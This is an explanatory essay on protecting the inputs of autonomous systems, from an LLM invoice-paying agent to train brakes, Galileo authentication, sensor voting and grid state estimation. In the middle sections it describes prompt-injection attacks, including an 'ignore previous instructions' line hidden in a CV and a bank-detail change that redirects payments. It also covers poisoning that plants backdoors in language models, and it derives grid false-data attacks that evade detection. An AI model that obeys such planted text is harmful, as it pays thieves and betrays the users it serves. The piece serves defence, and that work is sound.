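# Protecting the integrity of inputs to autonomous systems that take consequential actions

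## What input integrity is and how an autonomous system loses it

Input integrity means that an input comes from its stated source, is unaltered and current, and is fit for how the system uses it. It matters most in autonomous systems, which act without a person deciding each step. Examples include an autopilot, a relay that disconnects a power line, an insulin pump that sets its own dose, and a software agent that pays bills. Such a system has no information about the world except its inputs, so anyone who can corrupt an input can steer the resulting action without touching the system's code. A broken part can accidentally have the same effect.

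How much input integrity matters depends on the action. A consequential action changes the world outside the system and is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion, or a braking command. Designers protect such actions with gates, which are checks that an input must pass before the system uses it, or that an action must pass before the system carries it out.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company receives its supplier invoices in one mailbox. An agent built on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) reads the mail and looks up purchase orders and supplier records. The two consequential actions it can take are paying an invoice and changing the bank details on file for a supplier. Nobody at the company reads every email first, because the agent is there to save them that work.

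### Integrity, authentication and authorisation

Computer security traditionally has three aims: integrity, confidentiality and availability. U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the US statute on federal information security, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, availability as timely and reliable access, and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes authenticity. The invoice agent can easily lose one of these without losing the others. If a competitor reads the invoices, the company has lost confidentiality, but every payment is still correct. If the mail server goes down, the company has lost availability, and the suppliers wait. If someone swaps one account number on one invoice, the company has lost integrity and pays a thief, even though the mail is running and nobody has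 seen anything secret.

The word "integrity" has a narrow and a wide sense. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists some two dozen definitions. Most are narrow and say that data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority since its creation. The wide sense comes from satellite navigation and timing services, where integrity is a measure of the trust a user can place in the correctness of the information, and includes timely warnings when the user should not rely on it. An autonomous system needs integrity in the wide sense, because a sensor reading can reach the computer unaltered and still be wrong. It also needs freshness, meaning that a message is current and not a recording of an earlier valid one.

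*AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of integrity. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of data entering a system. Processing integrity means the system transforms its inputs correctly, storage integrity means stored and transmitted data stays correct, and contextual integrity means data flows only where the norms of its setting allow. These categories overlap in practice, because data a system stores can later become its input.

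Authentication means establishing who sent an input and that nobody altered it. NIST also uses the word for verifying the identity of a user or device, and has a separate term, *source authentication*, for assurance about where information came from. Authorisation means establishing that someone entitled to permit this particular action has done so. The closest of NIST's several definitions is verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. People often confuse authentication with authorisation, which is an expensive mistake in the invoice case. Even an email that certainly came from the supplier can only request a payment, because the right to order one belongs to the company's own finance staff.

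### What the system takes in

Commands and sensor readings are the obvious inputs. A full list is longer.

| Input | In a physical system | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A controller's order to a train | The finance manager's instructions |
| Sensor readings | Height from an altimeter | Scans of paper invoices |
| Retrieved documents | A patient's record | Supplier emails, purchase orders |
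| Stored memory | A saved calibration | Notes kept from earlier emails |
| Messages from other machines | Breaker status from a substation | The bank's payment confirmations |
| Software and model files | A firmware update | The language model, descriptions of its tools |

Stored memory deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an agent that keeps its conversation history also keeps any text an attacker has planted there. Summarizing the history preserves the planted text, and clearing the history also removes useful context. Model files have a similar problem over a longer period, because an attacker can poison training data and exploit the result years later.

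Software updates reach a system through a trusted channel. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, according to Schneier on Security, Russian hackers compromised the company's process for packaging its software. The malicious code went out to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and went undetected for 14 months.

### Fault, forgery and false or hostile content

Inputs lose their integrity in three broad ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

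A sensor fault can corrupt an autonomous system's input without any attacker, and one contributed to a crash near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching the airport when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed -8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, cut thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of landing. That response suited the height the autothrottle received, but the height was wrong. The autopilot meanwhile kept raising the nose to hold the glide path, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people. Dekker (2023) notes in a human factors report on the accident that no flag, light or warning in the cockpit marked the reading as faulty, although the crew had noticed trouble with that altimeter earlier in the descent. According to the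 Flight Safety Foundation, the Board blamed a "convergence of circumstances" in its final report, including an approach that air traffic control had set up high and close to the runway, and a crew that did not break off the landing despite signs that they should.

A forged input comes from someone other than its apparent sender, or someone has changed it on the way. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite scams from 2024 in which criminals cloned the voices of victims' relatives and talked the victims into sending money. Similarly, an attacker could email the invoice agent from an address one letter different from the supplier's. Replaying an old message is also forgery, since the attacker passes off last month's genuine request as a new one.

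The third case is an authentic input whose content is false or hostile. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter has a language model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate did send that CV, so a digital signature on it would verify. Content can also be false by mistake, as when a supplier's clerk types an extra zero and sends an authentic invoice for the wrong amount. A thief who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox can send email that passes every test of origin, so for practical purposes his email belongs in this group even though he is an impostor.

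### Instructions and data in one stream

The hidden line in the CV works because language models take in instructions and data together, whereas designers of older software can keep them apart. SQL, the language of database queries, once had the same problem. Programmers built queries by joining a user's text to their own, and attackers typed text that the database ran as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by letting the programmer send the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command.

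A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email arrive as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Prompt injection is text planted in material a language model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Security writers call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will find it. Indirect injection is the main concern for an agent that reads strangers' email.

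The name "prompt injection" comes from Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which describes an experiment by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison at first hoped for a counterpart to parameterised queries, with one slot for instructions and another for data. But one GPT-3 model already had such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the models' current design.

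David C reaches much the same view three years later. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore thinks developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but should not expect to eliminate the risk. Filters on incoming text give only limited protection, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the attack.

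Systems also differ in what a bad input can make them do. A false height reading can only make an autothrottle increase or reduce thrust, but a sentence in an email can make a language-model agent use any tool it has. David C advises judging the danger by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the invoice agent, that means assuming that anyone who can email it can try to pay himself.

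### The loop and the adversary

Raghavan and Schneier build these points into a general argument about agents. They start from the OODA loop, a model of decision-making that US Air Force Colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots, who observe, orient, decide, act and repeat. Boyd advised going through the loop faster than the opponent. Raghavan and Schneier write that traditional analysis of the loop assumed trusted inputs and outputs. An agent that reads the web or a mailbox cannot assume this, because the adversary supplies some of its observations. Speed is then no advantage and may hurt, because it leaves less time for checking.

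Attackers can interfere at every stage. Planted text and spoofed sensors corrupt observation. Poisoned training data corrupts orientation, the background against which a model interprets what it reads, and may do so months before the model is deployed. Tampering through fine-tuning (further training on new data) can corrupt decisions. In the last stage, each time the system calls a tool, it implicitly relies on the integrity of everything that came before.

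The claim about trusted inputs is too strong as history. Deception was part of Boyd's theory from the start. His briefing slides, in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, recommend operations that "cloud or distort" an adversary's observations, and they cite Sun Tzu on shaping how the enemy perceives the world. Raghavan and Schneier themselves mention stealth and jamming as successful attacks on radar. I think a narrower point is sound. Physics constrains radar signals, whereas text can contain any claim, and a language model receives the adversary's text through the same channel as its orders.

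From this, Raghavan and Schneier derive what they call a security trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent cannot verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent checks everything, but slowly, because AI itself cannot do the checking. A secure and fast agent must use a model with deliberately limited abilities. They give each pairing about a sentence, do not define the three terms, and offer no proof or measurement.

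The trilemma depends mainly on the premise that AI cannot do the checking. The argument for this premise is that delimiters around untrusted text fail because attackers can include delimiters, a second model adds a second target, and a system that verifies itself relies on the same corrupted mechanisms. These are reasons to distrust checks done by a model, but they don't apply to checks that involve no model. A few lines of ordinary code can compare an account number with the one on file in a millisecond, and no wording in an email will change the result. The trilemma is therefore more convincing for an agent that may take any action than for a single action with a fixed test.

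*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), by the same two authors, is more cautious in places. It says that the trilemma "probably" holds. It calls prompt injection unsolvable, yet concedes that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted inputs through one channel could be made immune. For a drive-through restaurant, the two would choose fast and secure, training the system narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. That system would be fast for burgers and slow for unusual requests, which suggests that a designer can make the choice request by request. The trilemma is therefore more useful as a rule of thumb for design than as a theorem.

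### One payment, from email to bank

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €12,400. Payment comes at the end of a series of steps, and each step could include a check that can stop the payment.

1. The email reaches the company's mail server. A gate here can authenticate the sending domain. It stops a forged sender and lets through a thief who is using the supplier's real mailbox.
2. Software extracts the text of the email and its attachment and places it in the model's prompt, next to the company's instructions. A filter can look for planted instructions before the model reads them.
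3. The agent retrieves the purchase order, the supplier's record and any notes it saved earlier. A gate can compare the invoice with them: did the company order these goods, at this price, and is this the account on file? The comparison is only as good as the records.
4. The model proposes an action: pay €12,400 to a given account. Ordinary code can check where the account number came from, with the help of integrity labels, tags that record whether a piece of data is trusted. A number from the supplier's record may pass where a number from the email may not.
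5. A person in the finance department sees the proposed payment and grants or refuses approval, meaning permission for this one action.
6. The request reaches the payment system, which can demand a signed authorisation that names the payee, the account and the amount, and reject a request that departs from it.
7. The payment system sends the transfer to the bank. A last gate can hold the money for a day, or drop the agent into a fallback state, a reduced mode in which it prepares payments and sends none, if one of the earlier checks is out of order.

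After the seventh step, getting the money back depends on the bank, the law and luck.

The agent's other power, changing a supplier's bank details, needs gates as strict as those on payments, even though it edits only one database field and anyone can reverse the edit. A thief can exploit it without sending an invoice. In March he writes in the supplier's name that it has changed banks, and the agent updates the record. In April the real supplier sends a real invoice. The sender is genuine, the goods match the order, the text contains no planted instruction, and the account number comes from the company's own file. A finance clerk who compares the payment with the record will find that they agree. The money can still go to the thief even if every gate on the April payment works as designed.

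## Verifying the source of an input with cryptography

Of the checks a system can run on an email before making a bank transfer, cryptographic ones use the fewest resources. In about a millisecond, a computer can check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way. The check uses either a message authentication code, where the sender and receiver share a secret key, or a digital signature, where only the sender has the secret key.

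### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Suppose a railway installs the same random key, k, in a control centre and a train.

1. The control centre writes a message m, such as "train 7, brake".
2. It computes the tag t = MAC(k, m) and transmits m and t together.
3. The train computes the tag again from the message it received and its own copy of k, and compares the result with t. If the two differ, it discards the message.

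HMAC, a widely used construction, computes the tag t = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m)). H is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a fixed-length number that nobody can feasibly reverse. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and a and b are public constants. If an attacker changes one letter of m, the correct tag changes completely, and without k the attacker can only guess the new one. With a 128-bit tag, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

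A checksum looks similar but uses no key. Checksums work well for catching random errors in messages, such as those caused by radio noise, but anyone who knows the formula can compute the right checksum for a message they invented.

With a MAC, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If a company and its supplier shared a key, the company could forge the supplier's invoices, and neither could prove to a court which of them had written a disputed one. Sharing a key widely is also risky. If every train in a country held the same key, a thief who extracted it from one stolen radio could forge commands to all of them.

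### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and transforms the hash with the private key. The receiver hashes the message again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the hash.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this is possible. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. The signer takes the message's hash h and computes the signature s = hᵈ mod n, the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n. The receiver checks that sᵉ mod n equals h. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a message whose hash is 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The receiver computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches. If someone had altered the message so that its hash was 5, the check would fail.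 These numbers are much too small to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to calculate d. Real RSA keys use an n of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with known methods and existing computers.

A device that only verifies signatures doesn't need a secret key, so every train can safely carry the same public key. The receiver must know whose public key it is using. It usually relies on a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an authority it already trusts, that a key belongs to a particular organisation. Email uses a simpler arrangement called DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs each message and the receiver looks up the public key in the DNS records of the sender's domain. A thief with a lookalike domain can validly sign emails from it, so the invoice agent has to check that the verified domain matches the one in the supplier's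 record.

### Replay and freshness

A valid tag or signature does not show when the message was sent. Suppose the company's payment system sends its bank the message "Pay €12,400 to account 881" with a correct tag. If the owner of account 881 records the message and the tag, he can send both again the next day without knowing the key. The bank will compute the tag, find that it matches, and pay a second time.

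The remedy is to add a value that changes with every message and have the tag cover it. One option is a counter. The company numbers its payments, and the bank records that it has processed number 57 and rejects any later message with that number. The thief cannot change 57 to 58, because he would need a new tag. Both sides have to preserve their count through crashes and power cuts. A counter also shows the order of messages but not their age, so an attacker who intercepts number 58 can deliver it a week later if the bank has not accepted a newer message.

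Timestamps limit how old a message can be. If the bank rejects anything older than 30 seconds, it will reject a message recorded yesterday, but a replay within 30 seconds will work unless the bank also remembers recent messages. The sender's and the bank's clocks must agree, and the clock becomes another input that an attacker may try to corrupt.

With a challenge, the bank sends the company a fresh random number, and the company includes it in the message before computing the tag. A recording of an old message contains the wrong number. This method works without a clock or a stored sequence, but it requires a two-way link and time for an extra exchange. A satellite that broadcasts to millions of receivers has no such link, and an emergency braking command may be too urgent for the extra exchange.

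Replay is a practical problem in vehicle brakes. *Trailer Power Line Communications (PLC) J2497*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that a nearby attacker could trigger diagnostic functions in truck trailers' brake controllers by replaying messages. In November 2026, *Elecbrakes Updates EB2, VM1, ELBC2000* (gHale, 2026) reported that a wireless trailer brake controller had a replay flaw and functions without authentication, which could have let an attacker take control of the trailer's brakes. The manufacturer had an update ready, presumably because one company designs the whole product.

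### Train brakes without authentication

Railways have found such flaws much harder to fix. Poland's trains brake when they receive an emergency radio signal called radio-stop, which is analogue and carries no authentication. Over a weekend in late August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that another 25 trains stopped the following Tuesday. Police arrested two men, one of them a serving officer. The Russian national anthem reportedly played over railway radios during the disruption, but Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) also cites an assessment on a leading cybersecurity website that a prank was the most likely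 explanation.

The president of PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK), which runs the network, played down the incidents. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, he says that false signals are fairly common, never affect safety and delay passenger trains by at most about 15 minutes, and that radio-stop has prevented many dangerous events. This is a good reason to keep the signal open, since a false stop usually causes a short delay and a missed one could kill people. Poland's internal security agency (ABW) viewed a later case as more serious. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes a man arrested in Wrocław in April 2025 who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for over a year, and says he risked causing a major rail disaster, so the safety of a stop evidently depends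 on where the train stops.

The permanent fix is GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways that can encode the stop signal. Replacing the old radios would cost about 200 million złoty (roughly €45 million), by the PLK president's estimate, and train operators would pay much of it. The infrastructure ministry told parliament in January 2025 that PLK could switch off analogue radio-stop completely only once GSM-R was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Contractors had installed GSM-R on about 1,600 km of line, and the current project covers about 13,800 km. The ministry could give no completion date because PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. Meanwhile, PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a modified signal, which would be harder to imitate.

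Installed equipment may not yet be in use. The first GSM-R sections went into full operation in December 2025, and the next group, due on 8 March 2026, would extend coverage to about 1,500 km, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). The system would then cover about a ninth of its planned length, two and a half years after the August incidents. Digital radio also has its own risks. In June 2026 a GSM-R failure halted trains across Germany for about two and a half hours, and German media blamed a faulty software update, according to GeekWeek Interia's *Paraliż kolejowy w Niemczech. Wstrzymano pociągi w całym kraju*.

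American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car sends data to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 CISA warned of a flaw in this link, CVE-2025-1727. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, the protocol relies on a checksum, so an outsider can create a brake command that the device will accept. This could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw affects every version of the protocol. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it, and an attacker could not do so over the internet.

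Researchers had been reporting the problem for two decades, with reports in 2005, 2012 and 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Neil Smith, who made the 2012 report, says the Association of American Railroads wanted real-world proof as well as laboratory proof, which was difficult to provide safely. Smith claims that an attacker with less than $500 of equipment could cause derailments or shut down the national railway. Chris Butera of CISA replied that widespread attacks would be hard because an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Butera's objection is mainly about scale and does not rule out an attack on a single train.

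Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that the flaw is in the protocol and that no software fix is currently planned. The railroad association has chosen a new radio standard, IEEE 802.16t. Ondas (2025), which helped develop the standard and hopes to sell the equipment, estimates that over 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 end-of-train devices need upgrades. It expected work to begin in 2026. *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives 2027 as the earliest date. Smith estimates that replacement will take five to seven years and cost $7–10 billion, according to CyberInsider.

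Much of the delay comes from the need for compatibility, since any locomotive may have to work with any end-of-train device. A new device that rejected unauthenticated commands would ignore a genuine emergency command from an old locomotive. If it accepted them during the changeover, an attacker could imitate an old locomotive. Authentication therefore gives full protection only after the last old unit is out of service, and the same is true of Poland's analogue radios.

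### Galileo's delayed keys

Satellite navigation is a harder case because each satellite broadcasts to all receivers and gets nothing back, so receivers cannot send it challenges. An ordinary MAC would not work either, since every receiver would contain the key and any owner could extract it and forge signals. Sending a signature with each message would take too long, because Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has room for only about 20 bits of authentication data per second, and a typical modern signature is 512 bits long.

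Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) solves this with MACs whose keys become public shortly after use.

1. The operator picks a random number and hashes it over and over to make a chain of keys, each of which is the hash of the next: Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ). The satellites use the chain in the reverse of the order in which the operator computed it. The operator signs the starting key, K₀, with an ordinary digital signature.
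2. During one 30-second period, a satellite broadcasts tags for its navigation data. It has computed them with a key Kᵢ that is still secret, so the receiver can only store them.
3. In the next period, the satellite broadcasts Kᵢ. The receiver hashes it and checks that the result is Kᵢ₋₁, which it has already verified.
4. The receiver uses Kᵢ to recompute the stored tags. If they match, the navigation data is authentic.

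Once Kᵢ is public, anyone can compute tags with it, but receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. Nobody can work out the next key from Kᵢ, because that would require reversing the hash. The receiver needs an independent source of time accurate to within roughly 30 seconds. If an attacker could set the receiver's clock back further than that, the receiver would accept tags forged with a key that was already public.

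Public testing of OSNMA began in November 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. Inside GNSS reports that by early 2026, attention had moved from launching the service to getting manufacturers and operators to adopt it. The service is free, but the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts it to purposes that do not affect the safety of human life, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it, so an aircraft's autopilot could not rely on OSNMA alone.

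OSNMA also doesn't protect the arrival times of signals, which a receiver uses to calculate its distance from each satellite, and better keys would not change this. It authenticates only the data describing the satellites' orbits and clocks. If an attacker retransmits genuine signals with a delay, the data is still correct and the tags still match, but each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance. OSNMA's timing check can't catch a delay this small because it works to within tens of seconds, whereas positioning depends on billionths of a second. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* describes the EU space programme agency's plans to extend OSNMA to GPS navigation data and to add a separate Signal Authentication Service that protects the distance measurement. Until that service is available, a receiver has to detect such delays in other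 ways, such as by comparing its position with other sensors. OSNMA also can't protect against jamming, which prevents a receiver from picking up the signal.

### Signed software and model files

A device can check the publisher's signature before it installs a software update. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash, and the device verifies the signature with a public key it has had since manufacture. Many devices repeat the check each time they start. An attacker can also replay an old version that has a valid signature but contains a security flaw the publisher has since fixed. A counter again prevents this. The device stores the highest version number it has installed and refuses anything lower.

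A language model usually comes as a set of files containing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its vocabulary and its settings. A publisher can hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest, so that one signature covers the whole set. For the invoice agent, checking the files against the signed manifest would detect someone replacing the model on a download server or on the company's own disk. The check covers only what is in the manifest, so if the agent loads tool descriptions from elsewhere when it starts, those need a separate check.

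Signing protects a file only against changes made after it is signed. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code before the company signed the update, so the malicious update passed customers' signature checks. A publisher can reduce this risk by having several independent parties build the software from the same source code and compare the results, because tampering with one build would produce a different file. This is much harder for a large model, since few organisations can afford to repeat the training and two runs rarely produce identical weights.

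### Provenance records for images and documents

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed records of where an image, video or document came from. A camera or editing program signs a manifest and attaches it to the file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and statements about the file's history, such as which device captured it, what edits followed, and whether a generative model produced any of it. When another program edits the file, it adds a new signed manifest that refers to the earlier one.

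To validate such a file, software verifies the signature, recomputes the hash, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority it trusts. If someone has changed the image without updating the record, the recomputed hash will differ from the recorded one.

A missing record proves little, because most images have none and anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot. A system could reject every input without a valid record. That would be practical for an insurer that gives its own inspectors signing cameras, but the invoice agent would have to reject most of its mail. Even a valid record describes only the file, not the scene. If a fraudster photographs a forged invoice with a signing camera, the record will correctly show that the photograph is unedited.

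### What a signature cannot prove

A signature shows only that someone with access to a private key signed exactly this content. A dishonest supplier can sign an invoice for goods he never delivered. A thief who steals the supplier's key can sign as the supplier until someone notices and revokes the key, and the receiver must learn of the revocation before it next acts. An honest supplier with a well-protected key can still get the amount wrong. A signed invoice is also only a request for payment, and someone at the paying company must sign separately to approve it.

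In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a language model's training data to teach it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, whatever the size of the model. They tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning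 data.

The main backdoor in these experiments was crude. It made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, so the results do not show that 250 documents could teach a model to redirect payments. They also do not show that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. They do undermine the idea that enough harmless text will dilute a small amount of malicious text, and one person could easily publish 250 web pages.

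Signatures would only partly protect against such an attack. A signed manifest of the training data would stop someone slipping in documents after the developer had assembled it. But if the documents were already in the data, the developer would sign the manifest, train the model and sign the weights, and every check would pass. Signatures on individual pages would identify the keys used, but an attacker can create as many keys as he likes. Page signatures would be most useful after the attack, because a developer who found one poisoned page could search for everything else signed with the same key.

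## Checking whether an authentic input is true

A signed reading from a broken sensor is still wrong. To find out whether an input is true, a system has to compare it with something else, such as a second sensor, an older record, or a model of how the measured quantities are related. These comparisons fail when too many of the sources are bad, or when the bad ones agree.

### Taking the median

Suppose an aircraft's three radio altimeters read 1,950, 1,960 and −8 feet. Their average is about 1,301 feet, and a lower third reading would reduce it further. The median, or middle reading, is 1,950 feet and would stay the same however low the third reading was.

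If there are at least 2f + 1 readings and at most f of them are bad, the median is reliable in the sense that it falls within the range of the honest readings. When 2f + 1 readings are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is in position f + 1, so f + 1 readings, including the median itself, are no higher than the median. At most f of those can be bad, so at least one is honest, and the median cannot be below the lowest honest reading. By the same argument from the other end, it cannot be above the highest honest reading. *AutoPilot* (2026), a paper on tuning the protocols that keep groups of computers in agreement, relies on this result to stop faulty computers from distorting performance figures by reporting extreme values.

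No rule can guarantee this with fewer readings. If two of four sensors read 10 and the other two read 15, there is no way to tell from the readings which pair is broken.

Bad readings can still move the median within the honest range. *DORA* (2023), which describes a way for computers to agree on an outside value such as a price, shows that the resulting error can be as large as the spread between honest readings. Suppose one of four computers is bad, and the protocol takes the median of the first three reports because the fourth might never arrive. The honest computers report 100, 100 and 104, and the bad one reports 1,000. If one of the reports of 100 is late, the median of the other three is 104, although the median of the honest reports is 100. The median therefore works best with sensors that normally agree closely. The error does not build up over time, because the honest readings in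 each round limit that round's result.

### Agreement among machines that may lie

Taking the median assumes that every computer using the readings has the same list. A faulty sensor can send 10 to one computer and 20 to another. Each computer then calculates the median correctly, but they may get different answers and act against each other.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and he or any of them may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

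Three participants cannot reliably agree on a command if one of them may send false messages. For example, computer A might send a braking command to computers B and C, which control brakes on the same train.

1. A is honest and sends "brake" to both. C is faulty and tells B that it received "release". B has to brake, because A is honest.
2. A is faulty and sends "brake" to B and "release" to C. C is honest and tells B that it received "release".

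B receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must brake in the second case too. By the same reasoning, C must act on the "release" it received from A, whatever B reports. So in the second case B brakes and C releases, even though both are honest.

Three computers cannot cope with one faulty member, and this limit extends to larger groups. If 3f computers could cope with f faulty ones, then three computers could each simulate f of them and so cope with one faulty computer. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as generals attacking within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard as exact agreement.

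Four participants can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The sender gives its value to three receivers, each receiver passes on what it got to the other two, and each takes the majority or the median of the three values it now has. If one receiver lies, the other two each still have two correct copies out of three. If the sender lies, all three receivers are honest, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result. This takes 9 messages. Handling two traitors among seven participants takes 156 messages, which is one reason designers try to avoid needing the method.

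Signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. If A signs its commands, C cannot forge a "release" from A. If A signs two conflicting commands, B and C can exchange them, detect the contradiction, and both apply a default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with unforgeable messages this works for any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive and the receivers can detect a missing one. But signatures only ensure that honest computers use the same value. If a sensor signs the same wrong height for every computer, the computers will all agree on it, so a system that takes a median still needs 2f + 1 sensors.

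### The residual test

Voting is simple when every sensor measures the same thing. In a power grid, one meter measures the flow on a line and another measures the power entering at a substation, so their readings should differ. The readings are still related, because the voltage angles (roughly, the timing of the alternating current) at each point of the grid determine all the flows. Control centres use these relations to estimate the state of the grid and look for bad readings.

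In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, there are m measurements, written as a list z, and n unknown state variables, x, with m at least as large as n. The matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any given state, so

z = Hx + e,

where e is the measurement error. The control centre chooses the state that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. The formula is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W contains the weights. It then computes the residual,

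r = z − Hx̂,

which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimated state would produce. If the size of r (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. Operators set the threshold by choosing how often they will accept a false alarm.

The smallest useful example has three sensors that measure one quantity. H is then a column of three ones, and if the sensors are equally accurate, x̂ is the average of their readings. If the sensors' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 gives a false alarm about 1% of the time.

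| Falsification | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 5 added to one | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.7 | 3.4, −1.8, −1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 added to two | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | 13.3 | 1.8, 1.6, −3.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 added to all three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |

Adding 5 to one reading raises the alarm, and the false reading has the largest residual. A common procedure is to remove the reading with the largest residual and run the test again, which works here. When two readings are false, the alarm still sounds, but the true reading now has the largest residual. Removing it leaves the two false readings, 15.1 and 14.9, which pass the test. When all three are false in the same way, no alarm sounds.

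### Falsifications that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the last row of the table is an example of a general weakness. Suppose an attacker picks any change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels out. The new residual is

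r′ = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The estimate is wrong by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones do too, whatever the threshold. The attacker has changed the readings to match a different possible state of the grid, so they are still consistent with each other, which is what the test checks.

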